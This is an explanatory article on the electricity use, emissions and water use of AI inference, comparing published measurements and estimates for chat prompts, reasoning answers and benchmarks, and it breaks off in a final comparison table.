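# The energy and carbon footprint of AI by use: science, code, images and video

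## How an AI request uses electricity and causes emissions

The energy footprint of artificial intelligence is the electricity that computers use to build and run AI models. Its carbon footprint is the greenhouse gas emitted by generating that electricity and making the equipment. Almost all of this computing happens in data centres, buildings that house thousands of servers and their power supply and cooling. Developers train a model before releasing it. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and each request uses more electricity. The volume of inference is growing fast. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026) note in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* that Google processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) in May 2026, up from about 480 trillion a month a year earlier.

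The energy used by a single AI request varies enormously. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most demanding video clip measured took about 6,300 times as much chip energy as an average chat reply. Much of the variation comes from how the hardware handles a request, but some of the differences between published figures arise only because the studies counted different things.

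Studies give energy in joules or watt-hours. A watt is one joule per second, so a device drawing one watt for an hour uses 3,600 joules, which is one watt-hour (Wh). A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills, is 1,000 Wh.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Software first cuts a text request into tokens, which are often parts of words, and sends them to a server. The server contains one or more accelerators, specialised chips that do most of the model's computation. These are either graphics processors (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, or Google's TPUs. An ordinary processor, memory and fans support them. The accelerators' own memory holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced.

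The work then has two stages. During prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt at once and stores intermediate results for each one in memory called the key-value cache. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on those before it, so the chip must read the model's weights and the stored results again for every token. Prefill is quick and keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. During decode, the chip spends most of its time moving data out of memory, and it draws less power than during prefill but for much longer.

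Generating the answer usually takes most of a request's energy. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on an Nvidia H200 chip. Sixteen requests, each with a 2,048-token prompt, used a total of 1,028 joules up to the first token of the answers and 11,455 joules up to the 512th. Generation after the first token used 91% of the energy, even though each prompt was four times as long as its answer.

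How much more energy an output token uses than an input token depends heavily on the set-up. Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, sent requests one at a time to an older A100 chip with efficient serving software and found that an output token used 750 to 850 times as much energy. For the sixteen simultaneous requests on the H200, the ratio was roughly 40. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting method for companies, assumes a ratio of only 3 for commercial services. These ratios are not directly comparable because the hardware and software differ, but they are consistent with each output token using less energy when more requests share the chip.

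### Batches and memory

Going through billions of weights to produce a single token is wasteful. Servers therefore process many requests together as a batch, and one pass through the weights yields a token for each of them. Niu and colleagues express the data that the chip must handle per output token as

**data per token = W / B + k × (L + 1)**

Here W is the size of the weights in bytes, B is the batch size, k is the number of bytes stored for each token of text, and L is the number of tokens in the request's history. The extra 1 covers storing the new token.

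For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, W is 14 gigabytes. A request running alone accounts for all 14 gigabytes for every token it produces, but in a batch of 28 its share falls to half a gigabyte. The second term is not shared across the batch, because each request has its own text, and it grows as the answer gets longer. In tests on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, an energy formula built from these two terms and the time taken per token came within 3.73% of measured chip energy.

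A larger batch makes each user wait longer for the next token, but it can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five, according to Chung and colleagues. Older estimates may not account for this. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft calculate that estimates which leave out batching and other standard production techniques overstate energy per query by 4 to 20 times.

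The energy used to generate an answer is the energy per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and a long answer raises both. The stored results take up memory in proportion to the length of the text and the number of requests in the batch. With long texts, they can take up as much memory as the model's weights, or more, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Once the memory is full, the server has to run fewer requests at a time, which raises the energy per token.

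Chung and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen 3 32B, an open model that can answer directly or first write out a long chain of intermediate steps (reasoning mode). On one Nvidia B200 chip, the largest batch was 512 for ordinary conversation and 128 for science problems in reasoning mode. Energy per token was 0.151 joules for conversation and 0.312 joules for science problems. Part of the increase came from the longer text, since the science answers used 1.5 times as much energy per token even when both batches were 128. The rest came from the smaller batch. The average science answer was also 11 times as long, at 7,035 tokens compared with 627, so energy per answer rose 23-fold, from 95 to 2,192 joules.

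A per-token energy figure from short answers is a poor guide to long ones. In tests by Vellaisamy and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.55 joules per token over answers of 128 tokens and 2.36 joules over answers of 8,192 tokens, with the same batch size and prompt length. Long prompts also reduce the energy savings from batching. For a smaller Llama model, batching sixteen requests cut energy per token 11-fold with 512-token prompts but less than 4-fold with 4,096-token prompts.

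### Power without work

A chip draws static power regardless of its workload, plus dynamic power that rises and falls with computation. If only 60% of its computing units are busy, the chip still draws static power for the whole run, so it uses more energy per computation than it would if all of them were busy. Small batches waste energy for this reason, as do slow processors or networks that leave the accelerator underused.

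GPUs also use electricity while waiting for requests. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power of 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days. One type, the L40S, drew about 110 watts with a program loaded but no work to do, compared with 35 watts with nothing loaded. In a separate test, power stayed high after more than half an hour of inactivity. Operators accept this power use because reloading a model would delay the next user.

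For the university's live AI services, such intervals accounted for 48% of GPU energy. When the researchers replayed request patterns from commercial services on their own chips, the share ranged from 7% to 65%. These replays kept the number of chips fixed, whereas a large operator can move models between machines as demand shifts. At Google, idle machines account for about a tenth of the energy of a typical prompt. In one experiment, packing requests onto fewer chips cut GPU energy to 56% of the level when requests were spread evenly, but response times at the slow end (the 95th percentile) rose by 80% or more.

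Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it from the whole picture in repeated steps instead of generating tokens in sequence. Their energy use depends mainly on model size, the number of steps, resolution and, for video, the number of frames.

### From chip energy to carbon

Many studies measure only the accelerators, because those chips have built-in power sensors. Getting from there to emissions takes two formulas:

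**electricity = accelerator energy × host factor × idle factor × PUE**

**emissions = electricity × grid intensity + embodied emissions**

The host factor accounts for electricity used by the rest of the server. GPUs typically take over 60% of a server's energy, according to *TokenPowerBench* (2025), so this factor is typically up to about 1.7. The idle factor accounts for machines kept on standby for peaks in demand and breakdowns. Oviedo and colleagues use a combined factor of 1.31 for uneven demand, spare machines and networking. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so it accounts for cooling and power conversion losses. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* uses 1.10 for the largest cloud companies and 1.56, from a 2024 global survey, for an unknown provider.

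Grid intensity is the amount of greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The usual unit is grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e), which counts other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Embodied emissions come from making and transporting the hardware and buildings, and carbon accountants spread them over the equipment's working life.

The factors vary between operators. Multiplying 1.67, 1.31 and 1.10 gives about 2.4, whereas Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found a combined factor of 1.72 for the median text prompt in Google's Gemini assistant. Their figure was measured on one company's machines, so using it for other operators assumes that their machines are similar.

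The conversion below relies on that assumption. It starts from 4,625 joules, the average accelerator energy Chung and colleagues found for answering a hard science question in reasoning mode, and uses the US average grid intensity of 341 g CO₂e per kWh.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator energy | 4,625 J ÷ 3,600 | 1.28 Wh |
| Data centre electricity | 1.28 Wh × 1.72 | 2.2 Wh |
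| Emissions from electricity | 0.0022 kWh × 341 g/kWh | 0.75 g CO₂e |
| Embodied emissions | 6,988 tokens × 17 g per million tokens | 0.12 g CO₂e |
| Total | 0.75 g + 0.12 g | 0.87 g CO₂e |

With a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.72, the electricity would be 3.1 Wh. The figure for embodied emissions, a default from *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, is even rougher. It matches 164 kg CO₂e for making one H100-class accelerator card, spread over four years of service at 2.4 billion tokens a year. Servers, racks, networking and buildings would add another 25 to 40%.

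### What a published figure covers

A measurement's system boundary is the list of what it includes. The 4,625 joules above cover only accelerators, while the 2.2 Wh cover a whole data centre, so the two figures are not estimates of the same thing. Boundaries also differ in whether they include training, embodied emissions and smaller models, such as safety filters, that may run alongside the main one. Elsworth and colleagues, for instance, count idle machines and these supporting models but leave out training, users' devices and the internet connection between user and data centre.

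A footprint must also be stated per functional unit, such as a prompt, a token, an image or a finished task. The choice of unit can reverse a conclusion. When Vellaisamy and colleagues lengthened a small model's answers from 10 to 512 tokens, energy per output token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, because the fixed amount of energy used to process the prompt was spread over more output. But total energy for the batch rose from 1,190 to 5,930 joules, so each request used about five times as much. Requests also vary in size, since one instruction to an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, can trigger 50 or more separate calls to the model.

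Carbon figures use one of two methods. Location-based figures use the average carbon intensity of the grid where the data centre is. Market-based figures reflect the electricity a company has contracted to buy, so buying wind or solar power lowers them even where the local grid runs on gas or coal. Google's 2024 averages were 345 g per kWh by the location-based method and 94 g by the market-based method. At those rates, the 2.2 Wh in the example would count as 0.76 g or 0.21 g of emissions.

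Most companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's rules when they account for their emissions. Since 2015, those rules have required both figures where contract data exist. A proposed revision keeps both but would require large companies to match clean-power purchases to their electricity use hour by hour. Hourly matching drew little support in a public consultation, and in July 2026 the Protocol's standards board asked for further work on the market-based method, according to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026).

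Water use depends on the cooling system and the source of the power. Many data centres evaporate water to remove heat, which uses less electricity than cooling by air alone. Google's data centres average 1.15 litres per kWh of computing energy, though the company plans to use air cooling at new sites in water-stressed areas. That average excludes the water consumed by power stations, which can be considerable for steam plants and is close to nothing for wind turbines. A national or company-wide average is therefore a poor guide to the water used for a particular request. Energy and carbon are the practical basis for comparing uses of AI, because most measurements of single uses are of energy, which can be converted to carbon once the grid is known.

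## A chat prompt: what Google measured and others estimated

The fullest measurement of an ordinary chat request comes from Google. In August 2025 Elsworth and colleagues, all at the company, reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in May of that year used 0.24 Wh of electricity, enough to run a 100-watt television for just under nine seconds. They also reported that it caused 0.03 g of CO₂e emissions and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops.

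### How Google metered its machines

The researchers did not meter individual prompts. They measured the machines that serve Gemini and divided by the number of prompts. To do this they listed every language model behind the app, including the smaller ones that route, rank and classify requests, and used Google's job records to find the machines running each model. A machine here means a host tray, which holds ordinary processors and memory, and the accelerator trays connected to it. Google's monitoring system recorded the power each tray drew, how long each machine spent assigned to a model, and how much of that time it sat idle. For each model, the calculation is then

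**energy per prompt = sum of (machine power × time × PUE) ÷ number of prompts**

The sum covers every machine and every hour for at least a day, long enough that half-finished prompts at either end make no measurable difference. Google measured during normal service, so the result reflects its servers' actual batch sizes and spare capacity, whereas a laboratory benchmark has to assume both.

| Component | Energy per median prompt | Share |
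|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | 100% (after rounding) |

Besides training and everything outside the data centre, the study leaves out data storage, and also internal networking, which the researchers judged negligible for text. Its figure covers only text prompts in the Gemini app, not requests for images or video. The researchers did not publish the length of the prompts or answers, or the mix of models and chips. Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that they did not precisely define a prompt either.

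The paper also gives a lower figure of 0.10 Wh, using a method that approximates how most benchmarks work. Counting only the working accelerators reduces the figure from 0.24 Wh to 0.14 Wh. Also limiting the count to the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, where the chips are busiest, reduces it to 0.10 Wh. The highest and lowest figures are both valid for the same service, but differ by a factor of 2.4 because of what they include.

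The paper's text and table give different values for carbon and water on this narrower basis. Google Cloud's summary uses the table's values, 0.02 g for carbon and 0.12 mL for water. The water value is consistent with Google's average of 1.15 litres per kWh, which gives 0.115 mL for 0.10 Wh.

### What the carbon figure depends on

Electricity accounts for 0.023 g of the 0.03 g of CO₂e. Another 0.010 g comes mostly from making the hardware, with a small part from Google's direct emissions. The electricity figure is based on Google's market-based average of 94 g per kWh, and a different grid intensity would change the result considerably.

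*Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 403 very large US data centres operating between May 2024 and April 2025 got almost 60% of their electricity from fossil fuels. The estimated carbon intensity of their electricity was about 561 g per kWh, 52% above the US average of 369 g. The table applies both carbon intensities to Google's 0.24 Wh and keeps the 0.010 g for hardware and direct emissions fixed.

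| Electricity supply | Grid intensity | Emissions from electricity | Total per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, market-based | 94 g/kWh | 0.023 g | 0.033 g |
| Google, location-based | 345 g/kWh | 0.083 g | 0.093 g |
| US average | 369 g/kWh | 0.089 g | 0.099 g |
| Very large US data centres | 561 g/kWh | 0.135 g | 0.145 g |

On the average US grid, the same computing causes about three times the published emissions per prompt. (The slightly lower US average of 341 g in the earlier worked example would give 0.092 g.) The last row is an average across many operators and does not describe Google's own sites. The choice of method also changes how important hardware appears. Hardware and direct emissions together make up 30% of the total in the first row and about a tenth in the second.

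### Why the median hides heavy requests

The 0.24 Wh reported for the "median prompt" is the average for one model, not the middle value in a list of individual prompts. The researchers calculated the average energy per prompt for each model and ranked the models from lowest to highest. They then counted prompts up the list until they reached half of the day's total, and used the average for the model at that point.

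The result of this method doesn't depend on how much energy the models higher up the list use. Suppose a light model answered 90 of every 100 prompts at 0.24 Wh each, and a heavy one answered the other 10 at 4 Wh each. The median would be 0.24 Wh, but the average would be 0.62 Wh, and the ten heavy prompts would use 65% of the electricity. If the heavy prompts took 40 Wh each, the median would still be 0.24 Wh.

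Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because they found that a small number of prompts, which had high token counts or ran on underused machines, consumed a disproportionate share of energy, and that these outliers varied a lot over time. The median is a reasonable guide to how much energy a typical user's prompt uses, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would understate the total. That calculation needs the mean, which Google has not published.

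In a simulation by Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft, the median energy use for an ordinary query to a large model is 0.31 Wh. A billion such queries use 0.73 GWh in the simulation, which adds 31% for uneven demand, spare machines and networking. Without that addition, the average is about 0.56 Wh per query, 80% above the median. If a tenth of the queries are long reasoning tasks, the total rises to about 1.7 GWh.

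### A 33-fold fall in one year

Between May 2024 and May 2025, the energy used by Google's median prompt fell by a factor of 33, and its emissions by a factor of 44. In May 2024, the median prompt must therefore have used about 8 Wh and emitted about 1.5 g.

The paper attributes a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to better use of machines. Some newer models use only part of their weights for each token, and others are small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. The carbon intensity of Google's electricity, calculated by the market-based method, also fell by a factor of 1.4, from 135 to 94 g per kWh. Emissions per prompt from hardware and direct sources fell 36-fold because each prompt needed less machine time.

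Because of how Google defines the median, moving most prompts from a large model to a small one would cut it sharply, even if the large model became no more efficient. Google lists its smaller models, Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite, among the reasons for the gains. The 33-fold fall therefore describes a changing service rather than the efficiency gain of any single model.

Google's total electricity use, water use and emissions all reached record highs in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Its AI infrastructure grew faster than its data centres' efficiency improved.

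### Other figures near 0.3 Wh

OpenAI's only comparable figure comes from a June 2025 blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh and compared it to running an oven for just over a second (Adolf, 2026, *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*). The post also puts water use at about 0.3 mL per query. It does not explain how OpenAI reached these numbers, what equipment they cover or whether anyone measured them.

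An outside calculation gives a similar result. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a typical query to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, uses roughly 0.3 Wh. It assumes that the model uses about 100 billion weights for each token and writes 500 tokens. At two arithmetic operations per weight, the answer takes about 100 trillion operations. The paper converts this to energy using the power of an Nvidia H100 server and how busy its chips are.

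None of those inputs is a measurement of ChatGPT. Llopis-Garcia (2026) notes in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* that doubling the assumed model size or answer length doubles the result. Epoch AI's figure replaced a widely quoted 2023 estimate of 3 Wh, which assumed older chips, a less efficient model and longer answers.

Oviedo and colleagues, whose study has since appeared in the journal *Joule*, started from server speeds instead. They divided the power of a server with eight H100 chips by the number of tokens it can generate per second, then multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer and by PUE. The server draws about 7.1 kW in heavy use. If it generates 2,300 tokens a second across all users, each token uses 3.1 joules. A 300-token answer then uses 0.26 Wh, or 0.31 Wh with a PUE of 1.2.

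The researchers repeated this kind of calculation 10,000 times for three open models with more than 200 billion weights, varying the answer length, power level and PUE. The middle half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

| Source | Energy | What the figure describes | What it counts | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh | Average for the model at the median prompt | Servers, idle machines, data centre overhead | Not published |
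| OpenAI | 0.34 Wh | Average query | Not stated | Not stated |
| Epoch AI | 0.3 Wh | Typical GPT-4o query | Servers, data centre overhead | 500 tokens |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh | Median of a simulation | Servers, data centre overhead | 300 tokens (median) |

These figures are close, but some differ more when put on the same basis. Adding the 31% for spare capacity and networking to the Microsoft estimate would raise it to about 0.41 Wh, compared with Google's 0.24 Wh. Model size matters even more. Llopis-Garcia adjusted published estimates for their token counts and compared them with a separate calculation based on measurements of open models. Estimates that could describe a top-tier model were 0.7 to 1.6 times the calculated value, but for a mid-sized model they were 2.4 to 7.2 times too high. So 0.3 Wh is plausible for a large model giving a short answer, but probably too high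 for many smaller models.

### Why benchmarks came out higher

The claim that public figures overstate production energy 4 to 20 times rests on a few comparisons. AI Energy Score, a public benchmark, measured 1.72 Wh per query for the open model Llama 3.1 70B, with the model processing one request at a time. Oviedo and colleagues adjust this to 1.01 Wh because commercial services commonly use a more compact number format. Their own estimate for the same model is 0.09 Wh, about a tenth of the adjusted figure. The International Energy Agency's estimates are nearly 4 times theirs for DeepSeek-R1 and about 20 times theirs for Mixtral 8x22B.

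Most of the difference comes from batching. Elsworth and colleagues likewise found that two benchmarks of Llama 3.1 70B differed sixfold, and expected the single-request benchmark to show higher energy use because it leaves the chips underused. Measurements with realistic batches are much closer to the Microsoft estimates. For Llama 3.1 405B, for example, two measurements came to 0.21 Wh, against an estimate of 0.39 Wh. Part of the remaining gap is due to most such measurements covering only the chips.

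But the correction assumes that servers are busy. Oviedo and colleagues, all employees of Microsoft, which sells AI services, took their speeds from Nvidia's tests of fully loaded machines. Google's measurements support the assumption of busy servers for one very large operator. A company running its own model for a few hundred employees may have small batches and long idle periods, so its energy per query could be closer to the older benchmarks.

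### Mistral's life-cycle assessment

In July 2025, the French AI company Mistral published a peer-reviewed assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model, produced jointly with the consulting firm Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME. A 400-token answer from Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, causes 1.14 g of CO₂e and consumes 45 mL of water. The figures exclude training, and Mistral did not give the length of the prompt.

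Those values are about 35 times Google's for carbon and 170 times for water, but they do not show a similarly large difference in computing efficiency. Google's clean-power purchases lower its carbon figure. Its water figure covers only cooling at its own sites, whereas life-cycle assessments normally also count water used for power generation and manufacturing. Willison (2026), who writes about AI software, called Mistral's report the best data available from a major lab but criticised it for not separating training and inference energy.

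### Inferring energy from speed

Outsiders cannot directly measure the energy a closed model uses, but they can estimate it from the model's speed. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) did this for 30 models. It combined public data on response times and tokens per second with a statistical estimate of the hardware behind each service, then applied each company's figures for PUE, water and carbon. It estimated that a 300-token answer from GPT-4o uses 0.42 Wh, including the server and data centre overhead.

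The energy an answer uses cannot be worked out from its speed alone. For example, a server might draw 7 kW and give each user 50 tokens a second. If 10 users share it, each token uses 14 joules and a 300-token answer uses 1.2 Wh. If 40 users share it at the same speed per user, the same answer uses 0.3 Wh.

Jegham is also lead author of a newer method, CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), which tries to estimate the missing batch size. The research and advisory company Sustainable AI Group released it in September 2026. The team ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 open models, recording how speed and energy changed with batch size and hardware. They then matched each closed model to the five tested models that most resembled it. Larger batches slow down each user's answer, so the team could use the closed model's published speed and the measurements from those five models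 to estimate its batch size, and then its energy per token.

Estimated energy use for the same task varies more than 30-fold between models. The most capable tiers use nearly four times as much energy on average as the lightweight ones. Price is only a rough guide to energy use, since the cheaper model had the higher estimate in about one in five comparisons.

These estimates are better grounded than a guess from speed alone, but they assume that a closed model uses energy much as similar open models do. A provider with different chips or more efficient software could run a model at the same speed with much less energy, and CLEER's estimate would not reflect the saving. This also limits confidence in CLEER's finding that newer models show no meaningful difference in energy from older ones. Google's 33-fold fall does not contradict that finding, because CLEER compares models on the same number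 of tokens, whereas Google tracked a service that could switch to smaller models.

No available tool measures the energy of Google's TPUs directly, so CLEER anchors its Gemini estimates to the accelerator energy that Google published. The estimates therefore cannot serve as an independent check on Google's figure. Llopis-Garcia reports that the method's combined uncertainty reaches 62% on the upper side.

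The carbon figures also depend on the assumed electricity source and PUE. By default, Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes that on-site gas generators supply the electricity, at 640 g CO₂e per kWh, and that PUE is 1.45, though users can change both settings. Google's figures are 94 g CO₂e per kWh and an average PUE of 1.09, so the dashboard's defaults alone raise the electricity emissions of the same computing about ninefold.

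Better data would have to come from the providers. No AI company has published how its models compare in energy use, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, but this documentation is for regulators, and Llopis-Garcia reads the requirement as mainly about training.

Berget AI, a smaller Swedish provider, has gone further by letting customers follow the emissions of each request as they work. *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (October 2026) introduced the company's method for calculating them. It puts the location-based emissions of a typical request to Kimi K3, a large open model, at 0.4 g of CO₂ in Sweden, 1.6 g in Ireland, 2.5 g in Germany and 3.2 g in Texas, on identical hardware.

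## A science question answered with step-by-step reasoning

The chat estimates of about 0.3 Wh assume answers of 300 to 500 tokens, but answers in reasoning mode often run to thousands. In January 2026, Chung and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the most detailed measurements of the extra energy. They ran open models on graduate-level science questions and on ordinary conversation.

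### What the Michigan group measured

The whole study covers 46 models and seven tasks, including code, images and video. The researchers varied the batch size and the number of chips for each model, which gave 1,858 configurations. They used Nvidia's H100 chips and the newer B200, and ran the text models on vLLM, software that companies also use to run models in live services.

The figures cover only GPU energy, not host processors or cooling. For text models, the researchers measured energy use while the server was handling as many requests at once as its settings allowed, then divided it by the number of tokens generated in that period. The results therefore describe a busy server and exclude idle time.

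The science questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard for non-experts even with a search engine. The conversation prompts came from a public collection of requests that people sent to chatbots.

| Average per answer | Conversation, reasoning off | Science, reasoning on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 717 | 6,988 | 10 |
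| GPU energy | 184 J (0.05 Wh) | 4,625 J (1.28 Wh) | 25 |

Both averages use each model's most energy-efficient settings on B200 chips. Google's median Gemini prompt falls between them at 0.14 Wh, also counting only the energy used by the chips.

The two columns cover different sets of models. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models appear only under conversation, and DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models appear only under science. The 25-fold gap therefore combines the effects of harder questions, reasoning mode and a different mix of models.

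### How 95 joules becomes 2,192

Qwen 3 32B answered both sets of questions, so its results can be compared without a difference between models. The table below breaks down the rise in its energy per answer by changing one thing at a time. The two middle rows are calculated from the study's per-token figures, not measured.

| Step | Energy per token | Tokens | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
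| Conversation, batch of 512 | 0.151 J | 627 | 95 J |
| Answer as long as a science answer | 0.151 J | 7,035 | 1,062 J |
| Batch reduced to 128 | 0.209 J | 7,035 | 1,470 J |
| More stored text per request | 0.312 J | 7,035 | 2,195 J |

The three changes multiply the energy by 11.2, 1.4 and 1.5, or 23 in total. (The last row differs slightly from the published 2,192 joules because of rounding.) If energy per token had stayed at the conversation level, a science answer would have used less than half as much energy.

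Energy per token also rises within a single long answer. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) let four reasoning models write up to 128,000 tokens. Energy per token rose by a factor of 2.0 to 4.9 between the first 8,000 tokens and the last. The server's memory stayed nearly full throughout, but as the texts grew, the server could run only 19% to 37% as many requests at once as at the start. The chips still drew 78% to 94% of their initial power, so fewer requests shared almost the same electricity.

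With Google's overhead factor of 1.72, the average science answer from Qwen 3 32B uses about 1.05 Wh of data centre electricity. Generating that electricity emits about 0.36 g of CO₂e on the average US grid, at 341 g per kWh. The average conversation answer uses 0.045 Wh, which corresponds to 0.015 g of CO₂e.

### Model design, chips and batch size

Some models use only part of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Qwen 3 30B A3B has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion per token. On the science questions, Qwen 3 32B, which uses all its weights for every token, needed 3.56 times as much energy per token as the 30B model. Total size also affects energy use, because all the weights have to fit in memory. The largest Qwen 3 model uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion weights per token, but it needs more chips and used more energy per token than the 32B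 model.

Newer chips usually use less energy. Chung and colleagues compared the B200 and the H100 at the same limit on the time between tokens. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons of text models, and the median saving was 35%. Most of the exceptions occurred when the limit was tight. With 50 milliseconds allowed per token, Qwen 3 30B A3B used less energy on two H100s, which could run a batch of 128, than on one B200, which could run only 64.

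A chip's memory also limits the batch size. GPT-OSS 120B fits on a single H100, but with room for a batch of only 64. Adding a second H100 allowed a batch of 2,048 and cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68%. A single B200 has more than twice the memory of an H100 and could run a batch of 3,072, so adding a second one only added overhead.

Storing each weight in one byte (the FP8 format) instead of the usual two can raise or lower energy use, depending on batch size. At batch sizes of 8 to 16, FP8 versions used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%, because converting between formats takes extra work. At batch sizes of 65 to 256, they used less in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of 11%. Yang and Armour, who kept their servers fully loaded, found an average saving of 27%.

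### The thirtyfold figure from AI Energy Score

News reports on reasoning usually cite a different source, the AI Energy Score benchmark, led by Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of the software company Salesforce. It rates models from one to five stars for energy use on a given task. Its second version, released in December 2025, added reasoning. Fortune (2025) reported that models that reasoned used 30 times more energy on average to answer 1,000 prompts than models that could not reason or had reasoning switched off. An earlier version of the same news story, Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), gave a figure of 100 times.

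In a well-known example from the release, a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, used about 0.05 Wh per query with reasoning off and about 7.6 Wh with it on, a 154-fold increase. The AI Energy Score leaderboard lists the higher figure, at 7,627 Wh per 1,000 queries, but not the lower one. With reasoning on, the model used 4.4 times as much energy as the plain Llama 3 70B, a model of the same size without reasoning, which the leaderboard lists at 1.72 Wh per query.

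Several small models appear on the leaderboard under both ordinary text generation and reasoning, and their ratios vary just as widely.

| Model | Text generation, per query | Reasoning, per query | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.012 Wh | 0.55 Wh | 46 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 0.004 Wh | 1.48 Wh | 352 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.018 Wh | 9.46 Wh | 514 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.018 Wh | 12.79 Wh | 697 |

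The most likely explanation for such large ratios is that the answers without reasoning were very short, but the leaderboard does not give answer lengths. Model size cannot be the main cause, because SmolLM3-3B used more energy per reasoning query than the 70-billion-weight model.

Some entries are hard to explain. Qwen3-30B-A3B used 11.1 Wh per reasoning query, while the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B used 0.30 Wh. The software used to run the models may be one reason. *AI Energy Benchmarks*, the documentation for the project's newer testing tool, warns that results from running a model directly are not comparable with results from a production server.

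The average of 30 is therefore a poor multiplier for other figures, but analysts use it that way. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* derives its range for reasoning models by applying the benchmark's factor to a chatbot baseline. Multiplying Google's 0.24 Wh by 30 would give 7.2 Wh, more than three times the Michigan average, which is 2.2 Wh with data centre overhead included.

### Why a batch of one inflates the figures

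AI Energy Score runs every model on H100 chips with a batch size of one, so each request is processed alone. The energy needed to read the model's weights isn't spread across several requests, and much of the chip is underused. Chung and colleagues say this inflates the benchmark's energy figures and makes them unrepresentative of real services.

Two models with 32 billion weights each show the size of the effect. On the leaderboard, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs used 4.79 Wh per reasoning query. In the Michigan study, Qwen 3 32B used 0.61 Wh per science answer. Both figures count only the GPUs, yet the first is about eight times the second. Part of the gap must come from the different prompts and the Michigan group's newer chips, but the chips' median saving of 35% would explain a factor of only about 1.5.

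Processing one query at a time (a batch of one) raises the energy measured per answer, but it shouldn't inflate the ratio between answers with and without reasoning. On a busy server, long answers reduce the number of queries that can be processed together, which raises the energy used per token. That can't happen with a batch of one, so the ratio for the same difference in length should be lower than on a busy server.

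According to the project's documentation, larger batches are common in practice, but the test fixed the batch size at one to make models comparable. Buyers can therefore compare two models on the same chips and prompts, and the documentation includes template clauses for procurement contracts. The watt-hour figures may also be realistic for a company or researcher whose server rarely handles more than one request at a time.

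The results for FP8 suggest that even the ranking of models may not carry over to a busy service. In a test with a batch of one, the compact version of a model could use more energy than the original, even though it would use less in production. Changing the chips affects the ranking less. When Yang and Armour ran the same models on four types of hardware, total energy varied about fourfold, but the order of the models hardly changed.

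The International Energy Agency also quotes the benchmark's results by type of task in a 2026 report, according to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*. Ritchie finds that the results for plain text queries agree fairly well with the companies' own figures. The reasoning results have larger problems.

### The same questions with reasoning on and off

Isolating the effect of reasoning requires keeping the model, questions and hardware the same. Yang and Armour, at the University of Oxford, made that comparison in October 2026. They tested 86 open models on seven benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, with full batches. The models included 44 versions that could run with reasoning on or off, and switching it on multiplied their GPU energy use by 3.7 on average.

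| Comparison | What differs | Batch size | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues, average | Questions, mode, some models | Large | 25 |
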